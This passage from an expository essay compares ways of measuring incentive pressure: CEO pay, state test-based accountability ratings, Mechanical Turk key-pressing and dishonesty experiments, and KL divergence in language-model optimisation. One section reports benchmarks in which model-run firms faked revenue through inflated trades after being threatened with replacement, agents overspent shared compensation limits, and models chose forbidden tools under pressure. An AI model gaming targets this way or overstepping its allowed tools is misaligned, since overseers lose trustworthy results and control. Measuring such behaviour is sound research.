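| Large (S&P 500) | 0.34% | $67 million |
| Medium (S&P MidCap 400) | 0.61% | $24 million |
| Small (S&P SmallCap 600) | 1.26% | $13 million |

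The two columns rank the groups in opposite orders, so which companies appear to put more pressure on their CEOs depends on the measure. That makes this disagreement worse than the one between sample count and KL divergence.

Executives' incentives also appear to have weakened over time when measured by ownership share, but to have grown much stronger when measured by the value of their stakes. Between 1992 and 2014, the median share owned by CEOs in the S&P 500 fell slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34 percent, while the median value of their stakes rose from $19 million to $67 million. The top three executives at the 50 largest companies had stakes worth 12 times as much in 2000–05 as in 1936–40, after inflation, but their ownership share had not returned to its pre-war level.

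### Which measure is right depends on what the CEO can do

The case for percent per percent rests on two assumptions, both of which Edmans, Gabaix and Landier call multiplicative. The first is that effort changes the company's value by a percentage, not by a fixed number of dollars. This is plausible for a new strategy or a more efficient production process, since the CEO can apply it across the whole company. The second is that the private benefit of shirking grows in proportion to pay. The economists defend this by pointing out that richer people spend more on most things, presumably including leisure.

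Dropping either assumption changes the answer. If shirking were worth a fixed number of dollars to every CEO, a better-paid CEO would need a smaller percent-per-percent incentive. Edmans and colleagues prove that the right percent-per-percent incentive is the same at every level of pay only if preferences are multiplicative, using a simplified version of the model without random changes in company value. On the effort side, an earlier study by George Baker and Brian Hall found that a CEO's productivity rises with company size, with an elasticity of about 0.4, which is between 0, which would favour the dollars-per-dollar measure, and 1, which would favour dollars per percent.

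Perks are the clearest case where the assumption about effort fails. An unnecessary corporate jet costs about the same in a large company as in a small one. According to the 2017 survey by Edmans and colleagues, a CEO who owns the median percentage of an S&P 500 company loses only $3,400 by taking $1 million in perks. A CEO whose shares are worth the median $67 million would gain $670,000 from a restructuring that raised the company's value by 1 percent. The model implies that in a large enough company, shares cannot deter perks even if the CEO is paid entirely in shares, because the jet barely affects the share price. Raising the CEO's pay doesn't help, since it also raises the value the CEO places on perks. The economists recommend that boards monitor perks directly.

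The same contract can therefore put strong pressure on a decision about strategy and almost none on a decision about a jet, so a single number for the strength of the incentive describes only one kind of action. Like KL divergence, this number leaves out direction, but here the direction matters before anyone has changed their behavior.

None of the three measures separates honest improvement from gaming. A CEO gains the same $670,000 whether the 1 percent rise comes from a better-run company or from accounts that mislead investors. According to the survey, any strong incentive contract also creates a reason to manipulate the performance measure, but this doesn't make having no incentives better.

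### Rating the stakes in American schools

During the 1990s, more and more American states attached consequences to test results. Depending on the state, poor results could stop a pupil from graduating, get a principal fired or lead the state to take over a school. To compare states, researchers had to decide how much pressure each combination of consequences created.

Loeb and Carnoy (2004), in *Does external accountability affect student outcomes?*, scored all 50 states from 0 to 5. A state scored 5 if it tested pupils in several grades, rewarded or sanctioned schools on the results, and required pupils to pass an exam to graduate from high school. Loeb and Carnoy compared these scores with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test separate from those the states use to judge their schools. Here, the state tests are the target measure and NAEP stands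 in for the true goal. Eighth-graders in high-scoring states made significantly larger gains in mathematics between 1996 and 2000. Loveless (2005) puts the effect at about half a standard deviation for a two-point difference on the 0-to-5 scale.

In *High-Stakes Testing and Student Achievement*, Nichols, Glass and Berliner (2006) compared this index with four other sources. Audrey Amrein and David Berliner had counted the stakes in each state. Christopher Swanson and David Stevenson had scored states' "policy activism" on 22 policies about academic standards and testing. Researchers at Boston College had separately classified the consequences for pupils and for schools and staff as high, moderate or low. The Education Commission of the States had listed the sanctions that state law allowed.

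Most of these indices agreed only moderately. The highest correlation between two different sources was 0.66, between the count of stakes and one version of Loeb and Carnoy's index. Even at that level, each index accounts for less than half of the variation in the other. The lowest was 0.12, between policy activism and one version of the Boston College classification.

Some of the disagreement arose within a single source. Loeb and Carnoy were unsure about four states and gave each two scores, such as 5 and 2 for New York. Nichols and colleagues turned the Boston College classification into numbers in two ways, and the two versions correlated at only 0.56. A clerical error may explain part of the low correlation, since Arkansas scores 1 out of 5 on one version and 8 out of 9 on the other, a combination that the published coding rules don't allow.

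### How comparative judgment works

Nichols and colleagues thought all these indices relied too much on the text of the law and too little on how people experienced it. A state might have the power to dismiss teachers over test scores but never use it. They therefore built a new rating by *comparative judgment*, a method psychologists developed for qualities that are easier to compare than to score.

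The researchers put together a portfolio for each of 25 states. It contained a short essay on the state's tests, a worksheet of possible rewards and sanctions with notes on whether the state had used them, and a selection of newspaper stories. About 250 people, mostly graduate students of education, made 346 judgments covering all 300 possible pairs of states. For each judgment, someone read two portfolios, which took one to three hours, and decided which state exerted more pressure and by how much. The 2006 paper records the answers as numbers from −4 to 4, but a follow-up study, *High-stakes Testing and Student Achievement* (Nichols, Glass and Berliner, 2012), describes the judges' scale as running from 1 to 7.

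The next step is to turn the pairwise differences into one number per state. Let d(i, j) be how much more pressure the judges saw in state i than in state j, averaged if more than one person judged the pair. The method looks for ratings s that reproduce these differences as closely as possible, by minimizing

Σ [ d(i, j) − (s(i) − s(j)) ]²

over all pairs. When every pair has a judgment, the solution is simple: each state's rating is the average of its differences from all the states, counting its difference from itself as zero.

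Suppose judges put state A 2 points above B, B 1 point above C, and A 2 points above C. These answers are slightly inconsistent, because the first two imply that A is 3 points above C. The averages are 1.33 for A, −0.33 for B and −1 for C, which put A 2.33 points above C. The method spreads the inconsistency across the three states without singling out one judge as wrong.

In the classical form of comparative judgment, many people judge each pair, and researchers infer the size of the difference from how often they agree, so nobody has to estimate it directly. Assuming people's impressions are normally distributed, if 84 percent of them pick A over B, A is one standard deviation higher. Nichols and colleagues had about one judgment per pair, so they relied on the judges' own estimates of size instead. Each judge normally saw only two states, which makes it hard to know whether one judge's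 3 meant the same as another's.

The final ratings ran from 0.54 for Kentucky to 4.78 for Texas. Adding the same constant to every rating would fit the judgments equally well, so the scale has no natural zero and is at best an interval scale. Texas's rating is about nine times Kentucky's, but that doesn't mean Texas had nine times as much pressure. The newspaper stories show how a policy works in practice, but they may also report how schools responded to it, in which case the rating mixes the pressure with some of its effects.

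### Kentucky and the effect of changing the index

As a check, two experts separately rated the 25 portfolios from 1 to 5. Their ratings had correlations of 0.68 and 0.63 with the new rating, and 0.57 with each other. The new rating agreed less well with the older indices:

| Earlier index | Score for Kentucky | Correlation with the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Amrein and Berliner, number of stakes | 4 (states range from 0 to 6) | 0.54 |
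| Loeb and Carnoy, strength of accountability | 4 out of 5 | 0.53 or 0.45 |
| Boston College, severity of consequences | 4 out of 5, or 7 out of 9 | 0.51 or 0.59 |
| Education Commission of the States, sanctions in law | 4 (states range from 0 to 8) | 0.49 |
| Swanson and Stevenson, policy activism | 1.97 (states range from −1.61 to 2.46) | −0.18 |

Texas ranked first on the new rating and scored 5 on Loeb and Carnoy's index. Kentucky scored 4 on that index but ranked last on the new rating, well below Wyoming, which was second to last.

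The portfolio suggests why. Kentucky pupils did not have to pass a test to move up a grade or graduate. The state had paid schools more than $20 million in rewards for the period ending in 2002, but the legislature stopped the funding in 2003. The worksheet credits Kentucky with 10 of 16 possible sanctions, almost all from the new federal No Child Left Behind Act, and records no case in which the state had used them. The system looks strict by a count of legal powers, but a reader of the whole portfolio could reasonably conclude that little would happen to anyone.

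Timing probably explains some of the gap too, because Loeb and Carnoy used information from 1999–2000, while the new rating covers events up to 2004. The judges' ratings may also have been too extreme. Both experts read the same portfolio and gave Kentucky 3 out of 5, which would put it near the middle.

Nichols and colleagues then repeated Loeb and Carnoy's analysis of eighth-grade mathematics with the new rating. States under more pressure still had larger increases in the share of pupils who reached NAEP's basic level, with a correlation of 0.446. But schools can exclude some pupils with disabilities or limited English from NAEP, and excluding more of them may improve a state's results. When the researchers held exclusion rates constant, the correlation fell to 0.026. In a regression with 11 other variables, the rating did not significantly predict the gains.

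This is weak evidence of a complete reversal. A regression with 12 variables and 25 states can detect only very large effects, and the researchers could not get the original dataset, so the index was not the only thing that changed. When they used average NAEP scores instead of the share of students at the basic level, the correlation was 0.372 and fell only to 0.320 after the same adjustment.

The figure of 0.026 may be a mistake. Other correlations in the paper imply that exclusion rates had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the pressure rating. Adjusting for exclusion rates therefore could not lower 0.446 below about 0.4, unless the two calculations used different exclusion data. The safest conclusion is that the new rating makes Loeb and Carnoy's result less certain but does not overturn it.

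Later studies have not settled on an index either. *Are More Stringent NCLB State Accountability Systems Associated with Better Student Outcomes?* measured stringency partly by the difficulty of each state's proficiency standard and the smallest group of pupils for which a school was held accountable. It found inconsistent results across grades and subjects. But Carnoy reported in later work that states with stronger accountability had better eighth-grade mathematics scores over both 1992–2003 and 2003–2013. EdTrust, an education advocacy group that welcomed the finding, conceded that his definition of a strong system was open to debate.

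These indices are hard to use as a common scale because they are weighted sums or overall impressions, and nothing in them fixes the weights. Whether a graduation exam adds more pressure than the threat of closing a school depends on whose behaviour the researcher wants to predict. The exam acts mainly on pupils and the threat of closure mainly on staff, so two states can have the same combined rating even though different people are under pressure in each.

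### Time is exposure to pressure

Time under a target is easy to measure in years. But studies of organizations often cannot separate its effect from that of higher stakes, because the two tend to increase together.

In the study by Nichols and colleagues, the judges' rating of pressure covered each state's whole history at once. To get yearly ratings, one of the experts went back through the portfolios and scored every state for each year from 1985 to 2004. Dorn, the editor of the journal that published the work, calls this yearly series a proxy, unlike the main rating, which used many judges. A second reader scored five of the states and agreed only moderately with the first. For North Carolina, one of them initially dated the first pressure to 1990 and the other to 1996.

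On the final version of these ratings, the average state rose from 0.36 in 1985 to 3.36 in 2004, and no state's rating ever fell. Kentucky stayed at 3 even after it stopped paying rewards. Schools in 2004 therefore had, on average, both more years under testing and higher stakes than schools in 1990. If a study found more gaming in 2004, comparing the two years would not show which was responsible.

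Bonus size and stakes measure how strong the pressure is, while time under a target measures only how long it has lasted. Both strength and duration can affect the result, but one can change without the other. A test with no consequences applies no pressure from stakes even if it runs for ten years, and a new law can raise the stakes overnight.

We could combine strength and time by multiplying them, or by adding up the yearly ratings. Maine was at 1 until 1995 and at 2 afterwards, for a total of 29 over the 20 years. Virginia was at 0 until 1994 but climbed to 5 by 2003, for a total of 28. The totals are almost equal, although by the end Maine had mild pressure and Virginia had the highest rating on the scale. Adding ratings also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5, which nobody has shown.

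A simple model shows when such a total could work and when it could not. Suppose people adjust gradually to a target, so that after t years their displacement is

D · (1 − e^(−t/τ)).

Here D is the displacement they would eventually reach, which depends on the strength of the pressure, and τ is the time constant, in years, which is larger when they adjust more slowly. Early on, the displacement is approximately D · t/τ, so doubling the time has about the same effect as doubling D. Later, the curve flattens and extra time adds almost nothing, but extra strength still increases the displacement.

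If a weak scheme has D = 1, a strong one has D = 2, and τ is two years in both, the strong scheme produces a displacement of 0.79 after one year, which the weak one takes about three years to match. After two years, the strong scheme has produced 1.26, more than the weak one ever will. So no fixed exchange rate can convert years into strength, even in a model where time and strength act on the same behaviour in the same direction. In real organizations, D or τ could also change when staff leave, new teachers arrive or people discover new ways to game a measure.

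In the Kenyan scheme, the gain grew in the second year although the prizes stayed the same, so time under the target may have caused the growth. Training steps are more like years than bonuses, because they also count how long a process has run.

To separate the effect of time under a target from the effect of its strength, researchers need cases where one changed and the other did not, and the yearly ratings contain a few. Georgia's rating jumped from 0 to 4 in 1991 and stayed there until 1998, and California's remained at 2 from 1985 to 2000. Changes in behaviour during those steady periods would reflect time under the target, along with anything else that was changing in schools, whereas a sudden change in Georgia in 1991 would more likely reflect the higher stakes. The design is sound, but twenty-five states rated by one expert provide little data.

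Nichols and colleagues tested whether states where pressure rose more went on to make larger NAEP gains. Comparing states over the same years removes the upward trend they all share. Of the 39 correlations they calculated for separate ethnic groups, the four largest, from 0.37 to 0.73, were all for fourth-grade mathematics. The other 35 averaged 0.05 and varied about as much as expected by chance with 25 states. Nichols and colleagues suspect that early arithmetic responds to pressure because drilling for a test improves it more easily than any other part of the curriculum.

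## Can elasticities make the settings comparable?

Bonuses, sample counts and nats have different units. Elasticities, like those of CEO incentives with respect to company size, remove the units by comparing percentage changes. If x is the setting and y is the response,

elasticity = (dy/y) ÷ (dx/x) = d(ln y) / d(ln x).

An elasticity compares percentage changes, so it doesn't depend on whether a researcher records a bonus in shillings or dollars, or K in nats or bits. If a 1 percent larger bonus raises exam scores by 0.2 percent, the elasticity is 0.2, and we can compare that number with the elasticity of a gold score with respect to K.

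### Why the choice of axis still matters

Multiplying an input variable by a constant doesn't change the elasticity, but raising it to a power does. If z = xᵖ, then ln z = p · ln x, so the elasticity in z is the elasticity in x divided by p. Suppose a model's gain is proportional to √K, as it roughly is for small changes. Its elasticity is then 1 in √K and 0.5 in K, and researchers plot results against both. If K grows with the square of the number of training steps, the elasticity in steps is also 1.

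Sample count, n, is more awkward because K grows roughly with its logarithm. Since K = ln n − (n − 1)/n, the elasticity of K with respect to n is (1 − 1/n)/K, and a gain proportional to √K has half that elasticity.

| Horizontal axis | Elasticity at best-of-10 | Elasticity at best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| √K | 1 | 1 |
| K | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| n | 0.32 | 0.08 |

All six numbers describe the same gain. The problem is easy to miss with money because people usually count it in dollars, but nobody has shown that motivation depends on dollars rather than on their square root or logarithm.

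Elasticities also change along any curve that isn't a simple power of the setting. The equation that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, with d for √K, was R = d(α − β·d). Its slope is α − 2β·d, so

elasticity in d = d · (α − 2β·d) / R = (α − 2β·d) / (α − β·d).

This elasticity starts at 1 and falls to 0.67 halfway to the peak. It is zero at the peak, where d = α/(2β), and then turns negative, reaching −2 halfway between the peak and the point where the gain returns to zero. For the reinforcement learning equation, R = d(α − β·ln d), the same calculation gives 1 − β/(α − β·ln d), which is 0.41 halfway to the peak. The gold score therefore has no single elasticity, even for one method and one reward model.

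### Ten minutes of pressing keys

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, measured how people respond to incentives of very different sizes. They recruited 9,861 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid each of them $1 to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. Each pair of presses earned a point. The instructions differed in one paragraph, which came in 18 versions, and about 550 people saw each version. Five of the versions varied only the piece rate:

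| Piece rate per 100 points | Average points | Gain over no piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,521 | – |
| 0.1 cents | 1,883 | 362 |
| 1 cent | 2,029 | 508 |
| 4 cents | 2,132 | 611 |
| 10 cents | 2,175 | 654 |

Between the lowest and highest piece rates, the elasticity is

ln(2,175/1,883) / ln(10/0.1) = 0.144/4.605 = 0.031.

A hundredfold increase in the rate raised output by about 16 percent, but that output includes the 1,521 points that people scored without a piece rate. If we count only the gain over that baseline, the elasticity is ln(654/362)/4.605, or 0.13, which is four times the elasticity of total output. The elasticity of the gain is fairer to compare with models, because their gold scores are also gains over a baseline.

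Neither figure includes the largest effect in the experiment. Going from no piece rate to 0.1 cents raised output by 24 percent, more than the next hundredfold increase did. But a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Economists sometimes avoid this problem by dividing each change by the average of the starting and final values. Any increase from zero then counts as 200 percent, so introducing a rate of 0.1 cents would count as the same size of change as introducing a rate of 10 cents.

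DellaVigna and Pope also fitted a model in which people keep pressing until the cost of another point equals its reward. The reward is the piece rate p plus s, a motivation that people have even without one. They tried two forms for the cost of effort, which imply

power cost: points = ((s + p)/k)^(1/γ)

exponential cost: points = (1/γ) · ln((s + p)/k).

Here k sets the level of the cost and γ how steeply it rises. With a power cost, the elasticity with respect to s + p is always 1/γ. With an exponential cost, it falls as people work harder. The economists estimated both versions from the results at 0, 1 and 10 cents and used them to predict the other two:

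| Piece rate | Power cost | Exponential cost | Actual points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | 1,893 | 1,883 | 1,883 |
| 4 cents | 2,116 | 2,117 | 2,132 |

The standard errors of the actual averages are just under 30 points, too large to determine whether the elasticity is constant or falling. The difference hardly matters within the tested range, because the elasticity falls only from 0.034 to 0.029 in the exponential version. It matters much more at zero pay, where the power version implies that people's unpaid motivation is worth about one 14,000th of the 1-cent rate, and the exponential version about one 3,000th. Both estimates are very imprecise.

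The estimation method matters more within the range. Fitting the power version to average scores gives an elasticity of 0.03, and fitting it to the logarithms of individual scores gives about 0.05. Logarithms give more weight to people who barely try, and incentives affected those people most. Without a piece rate, 20 percent scored below 1,000 points, compared with less than 8 percent under any of the piece rates.

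An elasticity of 0.03 to 0.05 doesn't mean the incentives were weak. At 10 cents, the average worker earned about $2.17 on top of the $1 fee. But DellaVigna and Pope found in a pilot that nobody can physically score more than about 3,500 points, and each extra press presumably gets harder well before that.

Other versions of the paragraph show how loosely the size of an incentive tracks its force:

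- When the money went to the Red Cross, people scored 1,907 points at 1 cent per 100 points and 1,918 at 10 cents. The elasticity is 0.0025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although both groups scored about 25 percent more than people with no piece rate.
- A 1 percent chance of $1 per 100 points is worth 1 cent on average. It produced 1,896 points, about as many as a certain payment of 0.1 cents.
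- A single bonus of 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points produced 2,136 points. The 4-cent piece rate had almost the same effect but paid the average worker about 85 cents.
- People who earned nothing extra but read that many others had scored more than 2,000 points averaged 1,848.

Academic experts found these effects hard to predict. The economists showed 208 of them the averages at 0, 1 and 10 cents, then asked them to predict the other results. For the 0.1-cent rate, the average prediction was 1,657 points, which was 226 too low, partly because many experts expected such a small payment to discourage people.

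### Stakes and lying

Key-pressing experiments leave little room for gaming, because the points are exactly what the experimenters wanted. Experiments on lying come closer to the problem of a corrupted target measure. In a common design, a person rolls a die in private and earns more money for reporting a higher number. The researchers don't see the roll, but they can compare the distribution of reports with what a fair die would produce.

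Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This held even when experimenters raised the payoff 500-fold, so the elasticity of lying with respect to the stakes is close to zero in these experiments. Abeler and colleagues think people want both to be honest and to look honest. The desire to look honest may help explain why more money makes so little difference, since the most profitable report also looks the most suspicious.

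Other designs give different answers. *The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, analyzed 565 experiments of four types. Larger payments led to more dishonesty in sender–receiver games, where one player can mislead another, but not in tasks where people only report their own result. Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy found that lying increased with the payoff once people no longer had to worry about being exposed. Parasuram Balasubramanian and colleagues found that lying first rose with the stakes and then fell. Alain Cohn and colleagues found that people were more likely to return a lost wallet if it contained more money, which suggests a negative elasticity.

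An elasticity also depends on which response is measured. In their meta-analysis, Gerlach and colleagues found that similar shares of people lied about die rolls and in matrix tasks, where they report how many number puzzles they solved, but the liars exaggerated considerably more about the die. An elasticity for the share of liars could therefore differ from one for the size of their lies. The meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias in almost every measure of dishonesty. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that even experiments on reporting a coin flip differ too much to be meaningfully combined. If that is right, we could learn little about any particular bonus scheme from an average elasticity of lying.

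### Incentives written into prompts

A bonus and a sample count might be easier to compare if researchers could offer a bonus to a language model, most simply by writing the offer into the prompt. This would at least let people and models face the same setting, although it differs from rewarding the model in training because no money changes hands and the model's weights don't change.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested whether offering payment changes how well models perform. They gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small sudokus. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each prompt. The models answered correctly 68.1 percent of the time when told there was no payment and 68.6 percent of the time when offered 50 cents per correct answer, a difference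 that is not statistically significant. Belotti and colleagues conclude that models have no effort to adjust, since the wording of a prompt does not change the underlying computation.

That conclusion is too strong, because other wording does improve models' work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. A panel of three other models then compared pairs of texts without seeing the prompts. When only one prompt ended with an exhortation to do well, the panel preferred the text from that prompt in 76.8 percent of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie.

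Rewards did not have this effect, although the models could evidently do better work. Zhou and Ackerman first had each model choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94 percent of the rest. They then told the model that if its text won a competition, a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes. Texts written for an outcome near the top of the model's ranking beat texts written for one near the bottom only 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

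Neither experiment offered a range of payments, so we can't compute an elasticity from them. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) did vary the stakes, in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They had five models each play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000.

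A larger piece rate makes effort more worthwhile because the effort required stays the same. Here the gains and losses grow together, so in theory the elasticity should be zero. Instead, cooperation rates moved by up to 0.636 on a scale from 0 to 1, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated *more* if the prompt described them as selfish than if it described them as cooperative, but Claude and Gemini did the opposite at larger scales.

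Changing the units doesn't affect the researcher's calculation of an elasticity, but it can affect a model that responds to the number in the prompt. For example, offering a model 50 cents might not have the same effect as offering it $0.50. This sensitivity to units undermines the main attraction of elasticities.

Performance targets have clearer effects than payments. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coffee market with six firms, each run by a language model. When the only instruction was to maximize net income, none of the evaluated models traded with its direct rival. The researchers then gave two rival coffee roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days and told each that it would be replaced if it missed the target. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster and, in one run, a second copy of it ran the other. Each sold the other 30 kilograms of coffee at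 $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so that both could record $30,000 of revenue.

Whether such trades took place depended on which model ran the other roaster. They occurred in all three runs with a second GPT-6 Astra, in all three with Kimi K3.1 Pro, in two of three with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in none with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which refused although it had the same target. Adding one sentence to the prompt, either a warning about an audit or a ban on fraud, eliminated the inflated trades. This is gaming in the full sense, but Sugiura and colleagues used only one revenue target, so nobody knows how much more gaming a 1 percent higher target would cause. The size of the target may not be the most important factor, since one added sentence can stop the trades.

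Studies that compare several degrees of pressure usually describe those degrees in words. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested ten models in a simulated company whose service agents share a limit on the compensation they can pay a customer. Average payments rose 15 percent, from $62.83 under mild performance pressure to $71.96 under strong pressure. But the two conditions differed in several ways, and the increase in pressure itself can't be expressed as a percentage.

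*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) graded pressures such as short deadlines and scarce resources from 0 to 10. Models chose forbidden tools more often as the level rose, at rates that varied by model. But the levels describe situations, so level 4 is not twice level 2. Details outside the scale also had large effects. Giving harmful tools harmless names raised the rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini chose them, as the benchmark measures it, from 15.8 to 59.3 percent.

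### A ratio of elasticities as an exchange rate

Elasticities would be most useful in pairs. Suppose a bonus b and a divergence K affect the same response, with elasticities ε_b and ε_K. Small changes in the two have equal effects when

ε_b · (db/b) = ε_K · (dK/K),

so a 1 percent larger bonus matches a change in K of ε_b/ε_K percent. With an elasticity of 0.13 for the piece rate and 0.5 for K, the exchange rate would be 0.26. A 10 percent higher piece rate would then correspond to about 2.6 percent more KL divergence. These two elasticities come from unrelated tasks, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic.

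The ratio has an advantage over either elasticity alone because it doesn't depend on how we score the response. Squaring the response doubles both elasticities, and subtracting a baseline, as with the 1,521 points, increases both by the same factor. The ratio stays the same under any smooth monotone transformation of the response, as long as both elasticities refer to the same response at the same level.

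However, researchers don't yet have such a response. None of the experiments above paid people and applied best-of-n to a model on the same task with the same scoring. Without that, the baseline no longer cancels, and using 0.031 instead of 0.13 cuts the exchange rate from 0.26 to 0.06. An experiment could supply a shared response, since models can already do several of the tasks economists give people. But it would then be simpler to compare the scores directly. The key-pressing results, for example, show without any elasticity that a 40-cent bonus for 2,000 points is worth about as much as a 4-cent piece rate.

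An exchange rate also converts only changes. If both elasticities were constant, adding up the small changes would give

K = C · b^(ε_b/ε_K),

where C is an unknown constant. With the figures above, a tenfold increase in the piece rate would match a 1.8-fold increase in K. But the 1-cent rate itself could correspond to 0.1 nats or to 5. To find C, a researcher would need at least one bonus and one divergence already known to be equivalent, and a sufficient index has to supply exactly that kind of match.

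In practice the elasticities vary, so an exchange rate holds only near the point where someone measured it. On the best-of-n curve, the elasticity halfway to the peak is 0.67 in d. If it stayed at 0.67, quadrupling d would multiply the gain by about 2.5. But quadrupling d from that point takes the model to twice the peak distance, where the gain is zero. The exchange rate is least reliable near the peak, where an overseer would most want to use it. As ε_K approaches zero there, the change in K that supposedly matches a 1 percent larger bonus grows without limit.

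The elasticities also vary across tasks and incentives. Between 1 and 10 cents, the elasticity for a piece rate paid to oneself is about 12 times that for one paid to the Red Cross, even though the people and the key-pressing task are the same. For lying, the elasticity can change sign. An exchange rate based on the lost wallets would imply that more money corresponds to *less* KL divergence.

This instability arises partly because an elasticity combines the strength of an incentive with the difficulty of responding to it. In the power version of the key-pressing model, the elasticity is 1/γ, which depends entirely on how quickly the work gets harder. Two groups could have the same piece rate and value money equally, but the group that tires faster would have the lower elasticity.

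## Can a bonus be converted into KL divergence?

Economic theory might let us match a bonus to a KL divergence, which elasticities cannot do. Suppose a worker bears a fixed cost for each nat by which their results depart from a default. A given bonus then leads to a particular KL divergence, just as a reward does when developers train a model with a KL penalty. This also separates the strength of the incentive from the difficulty of responding to it.

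### Workers who choose a whole distribution

In textbook models of incentive pay, a worker picks a level of effort, and that one number fixes the chances of every result. Some newer models let the worker choose the chances directly. A salesperson could aim for steady sales or for a few very large deals, for example, and each spread of results has its own cost in effort. Economists call this *flexible moral hazard*. (Moral hazard is the problem of an employer who can pay for results but can't see how the worker gets them.)

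*Flexible Moral Hazard Problems* (Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes, 2024) works out which pay scheme leads a worker to choose a given distribution of results. For each possible result, the value of the pay to the worker must equal the marginal cost of making that result more likely, plus an amount that is the same for every result. If some result paid more than this, the worker would gain by shifting probability towards it.

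That condition holds for many kinds of cost. *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt* (Hebert, 2018) uses a divergence, so the cost of a distribution depends on how far it is from a default. *An analytically solvable principal-agent model* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2023) takes its costs from the same family, which includes KL divergence. Both papers use these costs to explain why contracts between investors and the people who run a business so often look like debt, not to measure pressure.

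If the cost is c dollars per nat, the worker's problem is

maximize (average pay) − c · K,

which has the same form as the objective in training with a KL penalty.

| | Worker | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | b dollars per point of the score | The reward model's score |
| Baseline | Results without the bonus | The reference model |
| Price of a nat, c | Unknown, in dollars | The penalty coefficient, which the developer sets |

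When the only possible results are success and failure, the condition from Georgiadis and colleagues implies that a bonus of b for success multiplies the odds of success by e^(b/c). For a worker who starts at even odds, a bonus of c, the price of one nat, raises the chance of success to 73 percent, the same as in the coin example.

### From the bonus to the divergence

The general case takes only a little more algebra. Let q(y) be the baseline probability of result y, s(y) its score and p(y) the probability that the worker chooses. Define a tilted distribution

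p*(y) = q(y) · e^(b·s(y)/c) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the worker's objective gives

average pay − c · K = c · ln Z − c · (KL divergence of p from p*).

The worker can't affect the first term on the right. The second term subtracts a quantity that is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so the worker's best choice is p*, which is the baseline times exp(bonus × score / c). *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the same formula for a model under a KL penalty, with β for 1/c.

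Now suppose baseline scores are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ. Tilting adds b·s/c to the exponent of the normal curve, and completing the square gives

−(s − m)²/(2σ²) + b·s/c = −(s − m − bσ²/c)²/(2σ²) + constant.

This is another normal curve with the same spread, whose mean is higher by bσ²/c. The divergence between two such curves is the square of the shift divided by 2σ². In baseline standard deviations, therefore,

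gain = bσ/c = √(2K).

bσ is the standard deviation of the worker's bonus pay at baseline, or roughly how much money depends on an ordinary good or bad result. Dividing it by c, the price of a nat, gives a number with no units, which a common scale needs. A teacher for whom bσ/c is 0.2 would be under the same pressure as a language model whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and whose KL penalty coefficient is 5. In Hebert's model, the variance of what investors receive plays a similar role by summarizing the losses from moral hazard.

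*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* comes close to this definition. Its objective multiplies the proxy reward by a pressure parameter λ and subtracts the KL divergence, so λ is 1/c. But λ depends on the units of the score. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ, and bσ/c reflects both changes.

Within a single experiment, this number would be a sufficient index if every kind of pressure produced a tilted distribution. Once the baseline and the target measure are fixed, each value of b/c gives only one tilted distribution, which determines how well the true goal is met. Best-of-n comes close to tilting. Reinforcement learning in the experiments by Gao and colleagues evidently did not, and whether people do is an open question.

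### The most that a nat can buy

Part of the result survives even if people don't behave like this at all. The divergence of p from p* can't be negative, whatever p is. Writing t for b/c, the equation above therefore implies that for *any* distribution p and any positive t,

t · gain ≤ K + ln(baseline average of e^(t·(s − m))),

with the gain in points. For normal scores the logarithm on the right is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

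gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

Since this is true for every t, we can choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. The two terms are then equal, and

gain ≤ σ · √(2K).

Aouad and colleagues use this argument to prove the same bound for a policy that chooses among responses with normally distributed rewards. They trace the square root to Russo and Zou's 2016 analysis of selection bias.

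The bound also gives the minimum KL divergence needed for a given gain. Raising the average of normally distributed scores by g standard deviations takes at least g²/2 nats, whether the method is training a model, paying a bonus or threatening to close a school. Tilting takes exactly this minimum.

The assumption that scores are normal can be relaxed, but not dropped. Mroueh proves the bound for any baseline whose scores are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning their tails are no fatter than those of some normal distribution. The standard deviation of that distribution replaces σ. For somewhat fatter tails, the bound has an extra term proportional to K, so the same divergence can allow a larger increase in score. Mroueh points out that a better training algorithm can't break the sub-Gaussian limit, because the limit depends only on the reference model's scores.

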